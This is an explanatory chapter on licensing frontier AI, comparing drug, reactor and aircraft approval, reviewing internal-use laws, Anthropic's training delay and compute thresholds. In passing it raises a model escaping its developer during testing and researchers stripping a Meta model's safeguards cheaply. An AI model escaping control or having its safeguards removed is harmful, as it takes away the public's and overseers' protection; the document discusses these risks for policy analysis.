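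A company might also decide never to release its best model, in which case a license to sell would never apply to it. Stix and colleagues point out that a system able to replace AI researchers, whose labor is scarce and expensive, could be worth more to its developer as a secret advantage than as a product.

### Permission before a sale in other industries

Stix and colleagues looked at how the United States regulates dangerous products that are still in development. Their examples include the registration of pathogen laboratories and the experimental use permits that companies need to test unregistered pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues these permits and considers earlier tests of a pesticide's effects on plants, animals and the environment.

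A new kind of aircraft needs an experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before its first test flight. The applicant must estimate how many flights or how much time the experiment will take and say where the aircraft will fly. The certificate confines the aircraft to that area and keeps it away from densely populated places.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats test reactors much like commercial power reactors. The builder must submit a preliminary safety analysis to get a construction permit, then a final analysis and a security plan to get an operating license. After that, the operator must report incidents and admit inspectors.

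The rules for new chemicals are looser. A company that makes a small quantity solely for research does not have to notify the EPA. It must review the evidence it has about health risks and warn anyone who may be exposed, including its own employees. If it wants to try out the chemical with a limited number of customers, it must first persuade the EPA that the trial poses no unreasonable risk. It must also state how much it will make, how many people will receive the chemical and how long the trial will last.

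These examples show that governments can regulate a product before anyone sells it. Stix and colleagues consider chemicals, pesticides and pathogens the closest comparisons for AI, since accidents with reactors and aircraft usually stay closer to where they start. They would adapt the limits on chemical trials into rules about who inside a company may use a model and for what purpose. These rules would need more frequent checks than limits on where an aircraft may fly, since an engineer can give a model new tools or run many more copies of it within minutes.

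### Which laws reach internal use

The clearest rule is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally and to send summaries of their risk assessments to the state, but they do not need the state's permission to use a model.

The European Union's AI Act may apply to some internal use. It covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use" in the EU, and Stix and colleagues argue that this could include a system that helps build its successors. The Act exempts research and development done before a system enters service. A recital, or introductory passage, also appears to exempt systems used only for scientific research, but Stix and colleagues say that recitals are not binding.

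Their argument has two weaknesses. For general-purpose models, unlike complete AI systems, the Act's article on scope mentions only placing them on the market. And a company that used its newest system only in California would not be putting it into service in the EU.

Stix and colleagues also cite Colorado's 2024 AI law, which defines deploying as using a high-risk system and does not say that the user must be a customer. The law was written for systems that help make decisions such as who gets a job or a loan, so it would rarely apply to a model that writes training code.

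### Reviewing a training run before it starts

Belfield proposes starting with a notification requirement and adding stricter ones as the risks grow. At first, a company would only have to tell the government about a planned frontier training run. The United States had such a rule under a 2023 order by President Joe Biden, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Later, the company would have to submit a safety case describing the model's expected abilities, the protection of its weights and the plans for testing. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve the run.

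Giving notice is a small burden on companies and would let officials prepare, but it would not make a model safer. A safety case would do more, especially against theft, because a company can show that its defenses work before there is a model to steal. It would be weaker evidence about loss of control, because it would rest on predictions about an untested model. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring further reviews during training and before internal use.

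Approval would also require a fast regulator. In *Governing AI R&D*, Alex Mark and Aaron Scher (2025) examine how US courts might treat these proposals. They think approval rules could survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which probably protects training algorithms but not weights. They see a bigger obstacle in the rules that federal agencies must follow. Congress would need to pass a new law, and the agency's procedures might then be too slow to keep up with the technology.

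Belfield's plan also depends on frontier models continuing to need huge training runs. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would make much less sense if better algorithms sharply reduced the computing power required, or if developers could spread a run across many sites.

In late November 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined possible legislation that would go further than requiring notice. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either step if the danger to the public was unacceptable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports giving the government this power but expects disputes over almost every decision, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature.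 He would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research, which officials could measure without predicting what a model will do.

Amodei would also make companies admit outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. METR's work at Anthropic shows that such evaluators may be able to tell the public little of what they learn. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. In a separate review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. A regulator would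 face the same uncertainty and would have to decide whether to stop the work.

### Classifying research

Governments could also keep some AI research secret. Mark and Scher take nuclear physics as their model. Around 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding papers that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. One withheld paper showed that graphite worked well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. After the war, the Atomic Energy Act made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government.

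A similar law for AI would let agencies classify dangerous methods and punish people who published them. Mark and Scher warn that courts would treat it as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. This is difficult even for nuclear weapons. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

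Secrecy might slow the spread of a dangerous method to terrorists or foreign laboratories, and companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. But secrecy would not stop the company that discovered the method from using it, so it offers little protection against loss of control. It could also make mistakes harder to catch, because fewer outside scientists could check the work.

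Slower research might limit theft more reliably. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill and less valuable methods to steal.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

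On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow down somewhat on its own. It had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what people intend). No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was still unsatisfactory in January. The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities research to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

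Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He proposed that a law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei called the 14-day wait a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

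The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a company can lose much of its lead without the technology arriving much later. Investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although other news may have contributed.

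The waiting period would have more effect if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to study superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay can be longer than the wait because every new model has to wait, but it is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

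These figures all come from one model of a process nobody has observed, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. They still suggest that a short pause before one training run does little unless other research slows too. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

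Anthropic has shown that a company can stop before pretraining to improve its security. But it chose the standard itself and will decide when it has met that standard. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, criticized this kind of arrangement when Anthropic made earlier, temporary changes to its pace, telling Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

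The 14-day wait would be difficult to verify from outside. Someone has to decide whether a model advances the frontier, and that decision is harder if the company improves the model in many small steps. Employees may still use the new model for safety research, and some of that work, such as fixing the software that trains models, also helps with capabilities. An evaluator inside the company could read records of what the model did during those 14 days, but would still have to judge what each task was for.

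## How product licensing works for drugs, reactors and aircraft

Unlike Anthropic, which could set the terms of its own delay, a company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. Companies that build reactors and aircraft also need a regulator's permission.

Most products don't need approval in advance. In *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, Black and Murray (2019) explain why governments have treated technologies differently. Radio stations had to share a limited range of frequencies, so governments regulated them early. Telephones had no such limit because anyone could put up another wire, so Congress did not regulate them until 1910, more than thirty years after Alexander Graham Bell's patent. Today the usual reason for requiring advance approval is that a product could endanger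 the public, and medicines are the standard example.

### A drug's path through the FDA

A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving the compound to people, it must file an Investigational New Drug application with the animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for each trial. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the agency has 30 days to review the application. It can delay or stop a trial if the risk to volunteers is unreasonable, the investigators are unqualified or the application lacks enough information about the risks. It rarely does so, and more often suggests improvements. This step is a form of research oversight, since it controls experiments rather than sales.

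Some companies send the FDA more manufacturing data than it needs for a first human trial. The agency's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by preparing only the required data.

The trials have three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, for several months to find out how much the body can tolerate. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. Researchers learn more about side effects and use the results to design the larger trials that follow. In Phase 3, they give the drug to 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years to test whether it works, usually by comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment.

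Most drugs that enter human trials fail. By the FDA's figures, about 70% move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25% to 30% from Phase 3. Multiplying these rates suggests that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs get through all three phases. Other published estimates are as high as one in six.

Until 2026 the FDA normally wanted two successful large trials before approving a drug, although a 1997 law allowed it to accept one with supporting evidence. In February, FDA leaders Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial would now usually be enough. They put the cost of a large trial at $30 million to $150 million.

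The old two-trial requirement had a statistical basis. A trial typically has a 2.5% chance of making a useless drug look beneficial, so 250 of every 10,000 useless drugs would pass one trial, but only about 6 would pass two independent trials. Prasad and Makary reply that companies seldom test inert substances any more, that scientists can also check whether a drug has the expected effects inside the body, and that two badly designed trials can both mislead. According to AJMC, a managed care journal, the change matters most for common diseases, because many drugs for cancer and rare diseases already needed only one trial. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, Al-Faruque (2026) reports that former senior FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

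After the trials, the company files a New Drug Application with the results of all its studies and a proposed label. The FDA can refuse an incomplete application. Otherwise it has 6 to 10 months to decide, according to FDA's *Step 4*. Physicians and statisticians examine the clinical data while pharmacologists examine the animal studies. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, altered or withheld results. If questions remain, the agency may consult a committee of outside experts. A senior official then makes the decision.

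If the FDA decides not to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter. The company can answer the agency's questions, run another study, appeal or give up. Approval can take much longer than the official timetable suggests. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported that seven drugs approved in 2008, almost a third of that year's new drugs, had taken at least two years from application to approval, and that one of them had taken five.

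A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years from discovery to approval. Estimates of the cost of each successful drug, including spending on drugs that fail, range from about $1 billion to more than $2 billion. Most of this pays for research and trials. The fee for reviewing an application is a little over $4 million.

Congress introduced these fees in 1992 to help clear a backlog of applications, according to ISPOR, a society for health economists. The fees pay for FDA reviewers but may also give drug companies influence over the agency. The AI Now Institute objects that the agency must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay (*What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a summary of an expert discussion). Fees also do not guarantee enough staff. The agency had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 after a mass departure the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA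 has over 1k open jobs*). In December it had only an acting commissioner, and some analysts expected no permanent one for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

The FDA approves a drug for the uses described on its label. Doctors may prescribe it for other purposes, but the company generally may not promote them. After approval, the FDA continues to collect reports of side effects and can require more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market. It needs these powers because even a large trial can miss a rare danger. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still plausibly be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 2,000 cases among two million patients.

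### The crises that led to drug approval

American drug regulation developed into its modern form between 1906 and 1962. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let officials act against mislabeled or contaminated medicines already on sale, but companies did not need permission to sell a new one. Vaccines were an exception, because Congress had required licenses for them in 1902, after contaminated diphtheria medicine killed 13 children in St. Louis.

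In 1937 a company in Tennessee sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug under the name Elixir Sulfanilamide. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and nobody at the company had tested the mixture for safety. More than 100 people died. Officials could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" implied it contained alcohol, which it did not. The next year Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but a company could start selling if the agency did not object in time.

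In 1960 another American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the US market, but the company had already given it to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also ended automatic approval and gave the FDA more control over human trials.

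Scandals gave Congress a reason to act, but regulators also needed reliable ways to test drugs. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) credit advances in pharmacology, statistics and clinical trial design with providing them. They also note that European countries long had weaker requirements than the United States and later tightened them. This is evidence against the common fear that strict rules in one country must give way to lax rules elsewhere, although the change took decades.

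### How reactors and aircraft differ

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies heavily on calculation because nobody can build thousands of reactors to measure how often they melt down, the way a drug company can test its product on thousands of people. Engineers list the ways that pumps, valves and power supplies could fail, estimate the probability of each failure, and combine the results to find the chance of serious damage to the reactor's core. The NRC's goal is less than one such accident per 10,000 years of operating a reactor. Designers of some newer reactors calculate a rate below one per million years.

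Experience cannot confirm a figure that low. The world's power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 years in total. In that time the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima badly damaged five cores, or about one for every 4,000 years of operation. Most of those reactors were old designs, and Chernobyl's could not have obtained a US license. But Fukushima also showed that risk calculations can greatly underestimate the danger if they treat failures as independent, because one tsunami disabled the backup power for several reactors at once.

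A reactor license covers a particular site and operator as well as a design. The people at the controls need their own licenses, and the NRC stations inspectors at every operating plant. Neighbors and other affected people can challenge an application at a hearing. These hearings often took years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Under new rules from October 2026, the NRC aims to finish most within about a year, partly by starting them before its staff complete the technical review.

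The NRC also decided that month to let companies use evidence from reactors that the Departments of Energy and War have tested. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), an applicant must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Earlier tests can save work, but the company still has to show that they apply to the new reactor.

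Neither change alters the safety standards. Both are part of a broader effort to speed up licensing. That effort includes a 553-page proposal that Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, calls possibly the most consequential in a generation. In 2026 the commission also issued its first construction permit in nearly 60 years for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor (NRC, 2026). It was the year's third permit for an advanced reactor.

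Aircraft regulators require both calculations and physical tests. The manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first agree which rules apply to a new design and how the company will show that it meets them. Before an airliner can carry passengers, its wings must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. The manufacturer must also show that everyone can leave a full cabin within 90 seconds using only half the exits. Some failures are too rare to test this way. If such a failure would destroy the aircraft, engineers must show by analysis that its chance of happening is at most about one in a billion per hour of flight. The FAA says certifying a new type of aircraft usually takes five to nine years.

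An aircraft's type certificate approves only its design. The factory needs a production certificate, and each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it matches the design and is safe to fly. Airlines and pilots need separate approval. The FAA lacks the staff to check everything itself, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of the work on its behalf. This practice drew heavy criticism after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

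### Required tests and a veto

Carpenter and Ezell describe approval regulation as combining the power to require tests with the power to veto a product. A government can have one of these powers without the other. President Biden's 2023 order made AI companies report some test results, but it gave officials no veto over a release. With many business permits, officials can refuse the permit but don't require tests, and the applicant only has to fill in a form and pay a fee.

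Together the two powers make companies test more than they otherwise would. The regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company would need for itself, and the company cannot sell the product until it provides that evidence. Drug companies also have reason to protect their reputation with the FDA, because a good one can mean a faster decision on their next application. Even successful companies soon apply again, since patents make new drugs more profitable than old ones.

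The FDA's influence over drug companies is greatest just before approval. The AI Now Institute argues that the agency becomes much less able to make a company act once its drug is on sale, although doctors can refuse to prescribe the drug and insurers can refuse to pay for it. The institute also values the system for the knowledge it produces. Drug companies once revealed little about their products, but required studies have taught doctors and the public a great deal about how medicines work.

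Carpenter and Ezell identify six conditions that make this kind of regulation workable for drugs:

- The product is identifiable. A drug is usually a particular molecule, so evidence from one group of patients applies to others who take it.
- Regulators can identify the firms. Drug development is expensive, and a company has to claim a patent to protect its invention.
- Scientists can measure the risks. They know most of the ways a drug can cause harm, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often each one happens.
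- Regulators can observe the testing. Companies must register experimental drugs with the FDA, and outside hospitals and statisticians take part in the trials.
- Regulators can observe development and sales. A secret drug would be hard to sell widely because insurers normally pay only for recognized treatments.
- The structure of the industry helps. There are few enough companies for officials to watch, and doctors and other professionals help enforce the rules.

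An earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), also lists the ability to observe test results and interpret them by agreed methods. Without this ability, a regulator could know that a company had run a test but not what the result meant.

Nuclear power meets most of the conditions easily, since nobody can hide a large power station or build one cheaply. Its weak point is measuring the risk of very rare accidents. This is easier in aviation because airlines operate millions of flights a year, and investigators can learn from minor failures before one causes a crash.

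Regulation helped create some of these conditions. Experimental drugs are easy to track partly because the law requires companies to register them, and doctors needed many decades to learn which side effects to look for. An industry that is hard to license today may therefore become easier to license later. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk is perhaps the greatest obstacle to approving frontier AI this way. They suggest governments start with lighter rules and learn from them, but acknowledge this could be a mistake if the worst harms are hard to undo.

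### When approval is worth the risk

A simple calculation shows how strict a regulator should be. Suppose a safe product brings benefits worth 100, while a harmful one costs society 10,000. If *p* is the probability that the product is harmful, approval pays when

100 × (1 − *p*) > 10,000 × *p*.

This is true when *p* is below 100/10,100, or about 1%. Wrongful approval lets a harmful product onto the market, causing a loss of 10,000, while wrongful delay keeps a safe product from people who would benefit, causing a loss of up to 100. With these numbers, it would be worth turning away almost 100 safe products to stop one harmful one.

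Suppose the company would earn 20 from a safe product and could lose at most 200, everything it owns, on a harmful one. It would then profit on average from selling if the chance of harm were below 20/220, or about 9%. If the chance is between 1% and 9%, the company wants to sell but the regulator should refuse. More testing may resolve the disagreement.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 products are harmful, and approving all 1,000 would bring benefits of 95,000 and harms of 500,000. Without a test, the regulator should refuse them all. A test that catches 90% of the harmful products and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones would pass 5 harmful products and 855 safe ones. Only 0.6% of the products that passed would be harmful, so the regulator should approve those, for a net gain of 35,500. If the test caught only 70% of the harmful products, 15 would pass, or 1.7% of all those that passed. The regulator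 should then still refuse every product, so a mediocre test can be expensive without changing the decision.

Testing also takes time. If each safe product's benefits would arrive evenly over ten years and then stop, each year of testing would eliminate a tenth of them. Even the better test would not be worthwhile if it took more than about four years. For a product with the same total benefits that became obsolete after one year, the limit would be about five months.

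### Evidence of wrongful approval and wrongful delay

The painkiller Vioxx is one of the best-known cases of wrongful approval. The FDA approved it in 1999, and its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Prasad and Makary acknowledge that the FDA approved many products that later proved unsafe or ineffective, even while it normally required two trials.

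The FDA could limit the damage by learning quickly from drugs already in use. In *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, Moore and Furberg (2014) examined how well this worked for 20 drugs approved in 2008. The eight that had received a faster review had a median of 5.1 years of clinical testing before approval, compared with 7.5 years for the others, Fox News reported. By 2013, five of the 20 drugs had a new or expanded boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, according to MM&M, a medical marketing magazine.

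Carpenter and Ezell recount that after five years, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments (31%) to do further studies and had submitted another eight studies for the FDA to review. Some of the rest may not have been due yet, but patients were taking the drugs while the FDA still lacked much of the evidence it had asked for. A regulator that approves a product early on the promise of later studies needs some way to make the company finish them.

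Slow approval can also kill people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against licensing AI, gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA first approved three years after it became available in Europe. The FDA took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay attributes thousands of deaths a year to these and related delays. It argues that officials have a reason to be too cautious, because the public blames them when a drug causes harm but rarely notices the patients who die waiting for one. In 1988, more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters, demanding experimental treatments for AIDS.

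The argument about incentives is persuasive, but the essay gives no source for its estimate of deaths. The estimate also counts only drugs that turned out to be useful. The caution that delayed propranolol also kept thalidomide off the American market, so a fair estimate would have to include the harmful drugs that the FDA stopped.

The introduction of user fees in 1992 provides better evidence, because reviews became faster while the required trials stayed much the same. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that patients had gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from earlier access to drugs, and had lost at most 56,000 to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. This suggests that the old reviews were too slow, but it does not show that companies could safely skip trials.

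Speed may also have made some reviews worse. In another 2008 study, Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, hiring more reviewers would be a safer way to speed up reviews than tightening deadlines.

Reactor licensing is expensive too. NuScale, an American company, said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its application for a small reactor design. Some of that money paid for engineering the company would have needed anyway. The NRC's technical review then took about three and a half years. Slow licensing can also lead to deaths if people burn coal in the meantime. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths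 from air pollution.

It is harder to say how many more reactors would exist under a faster system. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the operator waited about four years for a license to build two reactors. Construction then took more than a decade and finished about seven years late. The total cost more than doubled, to over $30 billion. Safety rules raised the cost of construction, but so did unfinished designs and poor management.

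The essay against licensing AI argues that delays would be even more damaging for AI, because a model is useful across the whole economy and is often replaced by a better one after only 10 to 15 months. A short product life does make slow testing harder to justify, but wide use can also increase the harm if something goes wrong. If the harm from a bad product were 1,000,000 instead of 10,000 and the benefit stayed at 100, a regulator should approve it only when the chance of harm was below about 1 in 10,000. Officials can estimate a drug's harms and benefits from decades of trials and patient records, but nobody has a comparable record for catastrophic harm from AI.

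## Deciding which AI systems need a license

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI offers regulators anything as stable as a drug, which is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy. Test results for one version of a model may not hold after fine-tuning or new scaffolding. If a company builds a second model with the same design and training data as the first, it is unclear whether the second counts as new.

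A licensing law must specify who needs a license and for what. The requirement could depend on the model, the finished system built around it, how someone uses it, or the company that develops it.

### One model in two settings

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that is good at both writing and finding flaws in software. A cookbook publisher uses it to edit recipes. A security firm gives the same model hacking tools and passwords, and lets it probe clients' networks overnight, unsupervised.

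If the license attaches to the model, the developer applies once, and customers such as a publisher or a security firm don't have to. The regulator can ask before the first sale how the developer protects the weights, which are worth stealing however customers use the model. But reviewers have to judge the model without knowing about those customers. They might refuse a model that nearly everyone would use for harmless tasks such as writing recipes, or approve one that becomes dangerous with tools they never saw. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that the EU's AI Act has this weakness. Its rules for the most powerful AI apply to models, which made sense when legislators drafted them, but agents and other complete systems may now be replacing models as the main source of risk.

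Licensing the finished system would let reviewers see the security firm's tools and passwords. The publisher has also built a system, so it would need a license too unless the law exempted simple systems. A firm that adds a tool every week would need to know when its changes had produced a new system. Carpenter and Ezell add that companies building on someone else's model often have less expertise and money for testing than its developer, and cannot see the developer's private information. Under drug law, which deals with a similar split, one company, the sponsor, is responsible for the application even if another company discovered the drug. An AI sponsor building on another company's model would need that developer's cooperation.

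If only certain uses required a license, the publisher would not need one. Another part of the AI Act takes a similar approach, imposing extra duties for AI in settings such as critical infrastructure and education. This can work for accidents and unfair decisions, because a hospital or school has no reason to hide what its system is for. It does much less to reduce security risk, because a criminal who wants the model to break into a hospital's computers will not apply for a license, and one of the publisher's employees could ask it for the same help. Licensing uses also would not cover a model that escapes while its developer is testing it.

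A license for the developer would cover all of a company's models, including those it doesn't release, and nobody would have to decide where one model ends and the next begins. But it would miss a small team that alters a downloaded model, and it would burden a large company's harmless products. California's SB 53 bases its requirements on both the developer and the model. Its strictest duties apply to companies that train frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats which companies to cover as a question California still has to settle as it implements the law. The answer matters elsewhere because New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. All three states focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

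Aviation requires separate approvals for the design, the factory, each aircraft and the pilot. AI law could also combine several triggers for licensing. Licensing the model is the best fit for the risks of theft and loss of control, because both can happen before the model has a customer. For the riskiest systems, regulators could also check what the model can access. But millions of models exist and almost all are harmless, so the law still has to specify which ones need a license.

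### Counting training operations

Governments have mostly used compute thresholds for this. Jared Kaplan and colleagues popularized a simple estimate of training compute in a 2020 paper:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights. Many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token, which is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The parameters used for a given token are called active. Processing a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. During training, calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per active parameter.

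Training a model with 10¹² (a trillion) active parameters on 10¹³ (ten trillion) tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is six times the 10²⁵ threshold above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". It is 40% below the 10²⁶ threshold that President Biden's 2023 order set and SB 53 now uses, but training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would exceed that threshold too. Caputo puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens, so an ordinary decision about how much text to use could put a model on either side of the 10²⁶ threshold.

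Biden's order also covered computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

These thresholds exclude most people who work with AI. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. A hobbyist will not reach either threshold by accident, but a well-funded startup could cross the lower one.

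David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the compliance costs of a proposed US threshold of 10²⁵ operations would be harder for smaller developers to absorb than for large companies, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He also said the threshold was about 100 times too low to single out the leading models, which he associated with roughly 10²⁷ operations.

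Compute can also help define when an altered model becomes a new one. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the trillion-parameter model, that threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The MIT researchers who stripped the safeguards from a Meta model for about $200 could have bought only about 10²⁰ operations at the price above. The rule spares people who make small adjustments, including dangerous ones.

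### Why a fixed line goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The number of operations needed would drop below the EU line after about 15 months.

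In December 2023, EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. If training efficiency had improved sixfold every year since, the total gain by December 2026 would be 216-fold. A model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations could then match one that would have needed about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in December 2023.

Small developers may not benefit this much. As Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many new methods help more in large training runs than in small ones. In the paper's invented example, a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. If real methods follow this pattern, dangerous capabilities would reach models trained with little compute more slowly than the sixfold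 figure implies.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that a licensing threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would already miss some frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now the company's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, and said that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

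A licensing threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed all of those models. Counting post-training would not have helped, since the totals already include it, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded the threshold. Even so, Kaplan's figures weaken Sacks's comparison, because if many frontier models used less than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold of 10²⁵ is within a factor of ten of them.

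Whether officials should raise or lower the licensing threshold depends on what the license is for. If they want to review the most advanced models, the threshold should keep pace with those models, which could mean raising it. If they are worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, that ability is no less dangerous because other models have become more advanced. The threshold then has to fall as efficiency improves, and each year it will cover smaller developers.

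### What the count leaves out

The kind of training data matters as well as the amount, because a specialized model can be dangerous at a size that would be ordinary for a chatbot. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, a thousandth of the general threshold. A distilled model can also seem misleadingly small if the compute count leaves out the training of the stronger model it learned from.

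The computing done when a model is used is a bigger gap. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it often does better when it can write more. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 2 × 10¹² for the trillion-parameter model. An agent that writes a million tokens while trying to break into a network uses about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, one thirty-millionth of what its training took. Adding this to the total would barely change it, but the extra reasoning might determine whether the attack succeeds. The AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training, and Caputo thinks lawyers would have to stretch that phrase quite far to cover the gains from reasoning.

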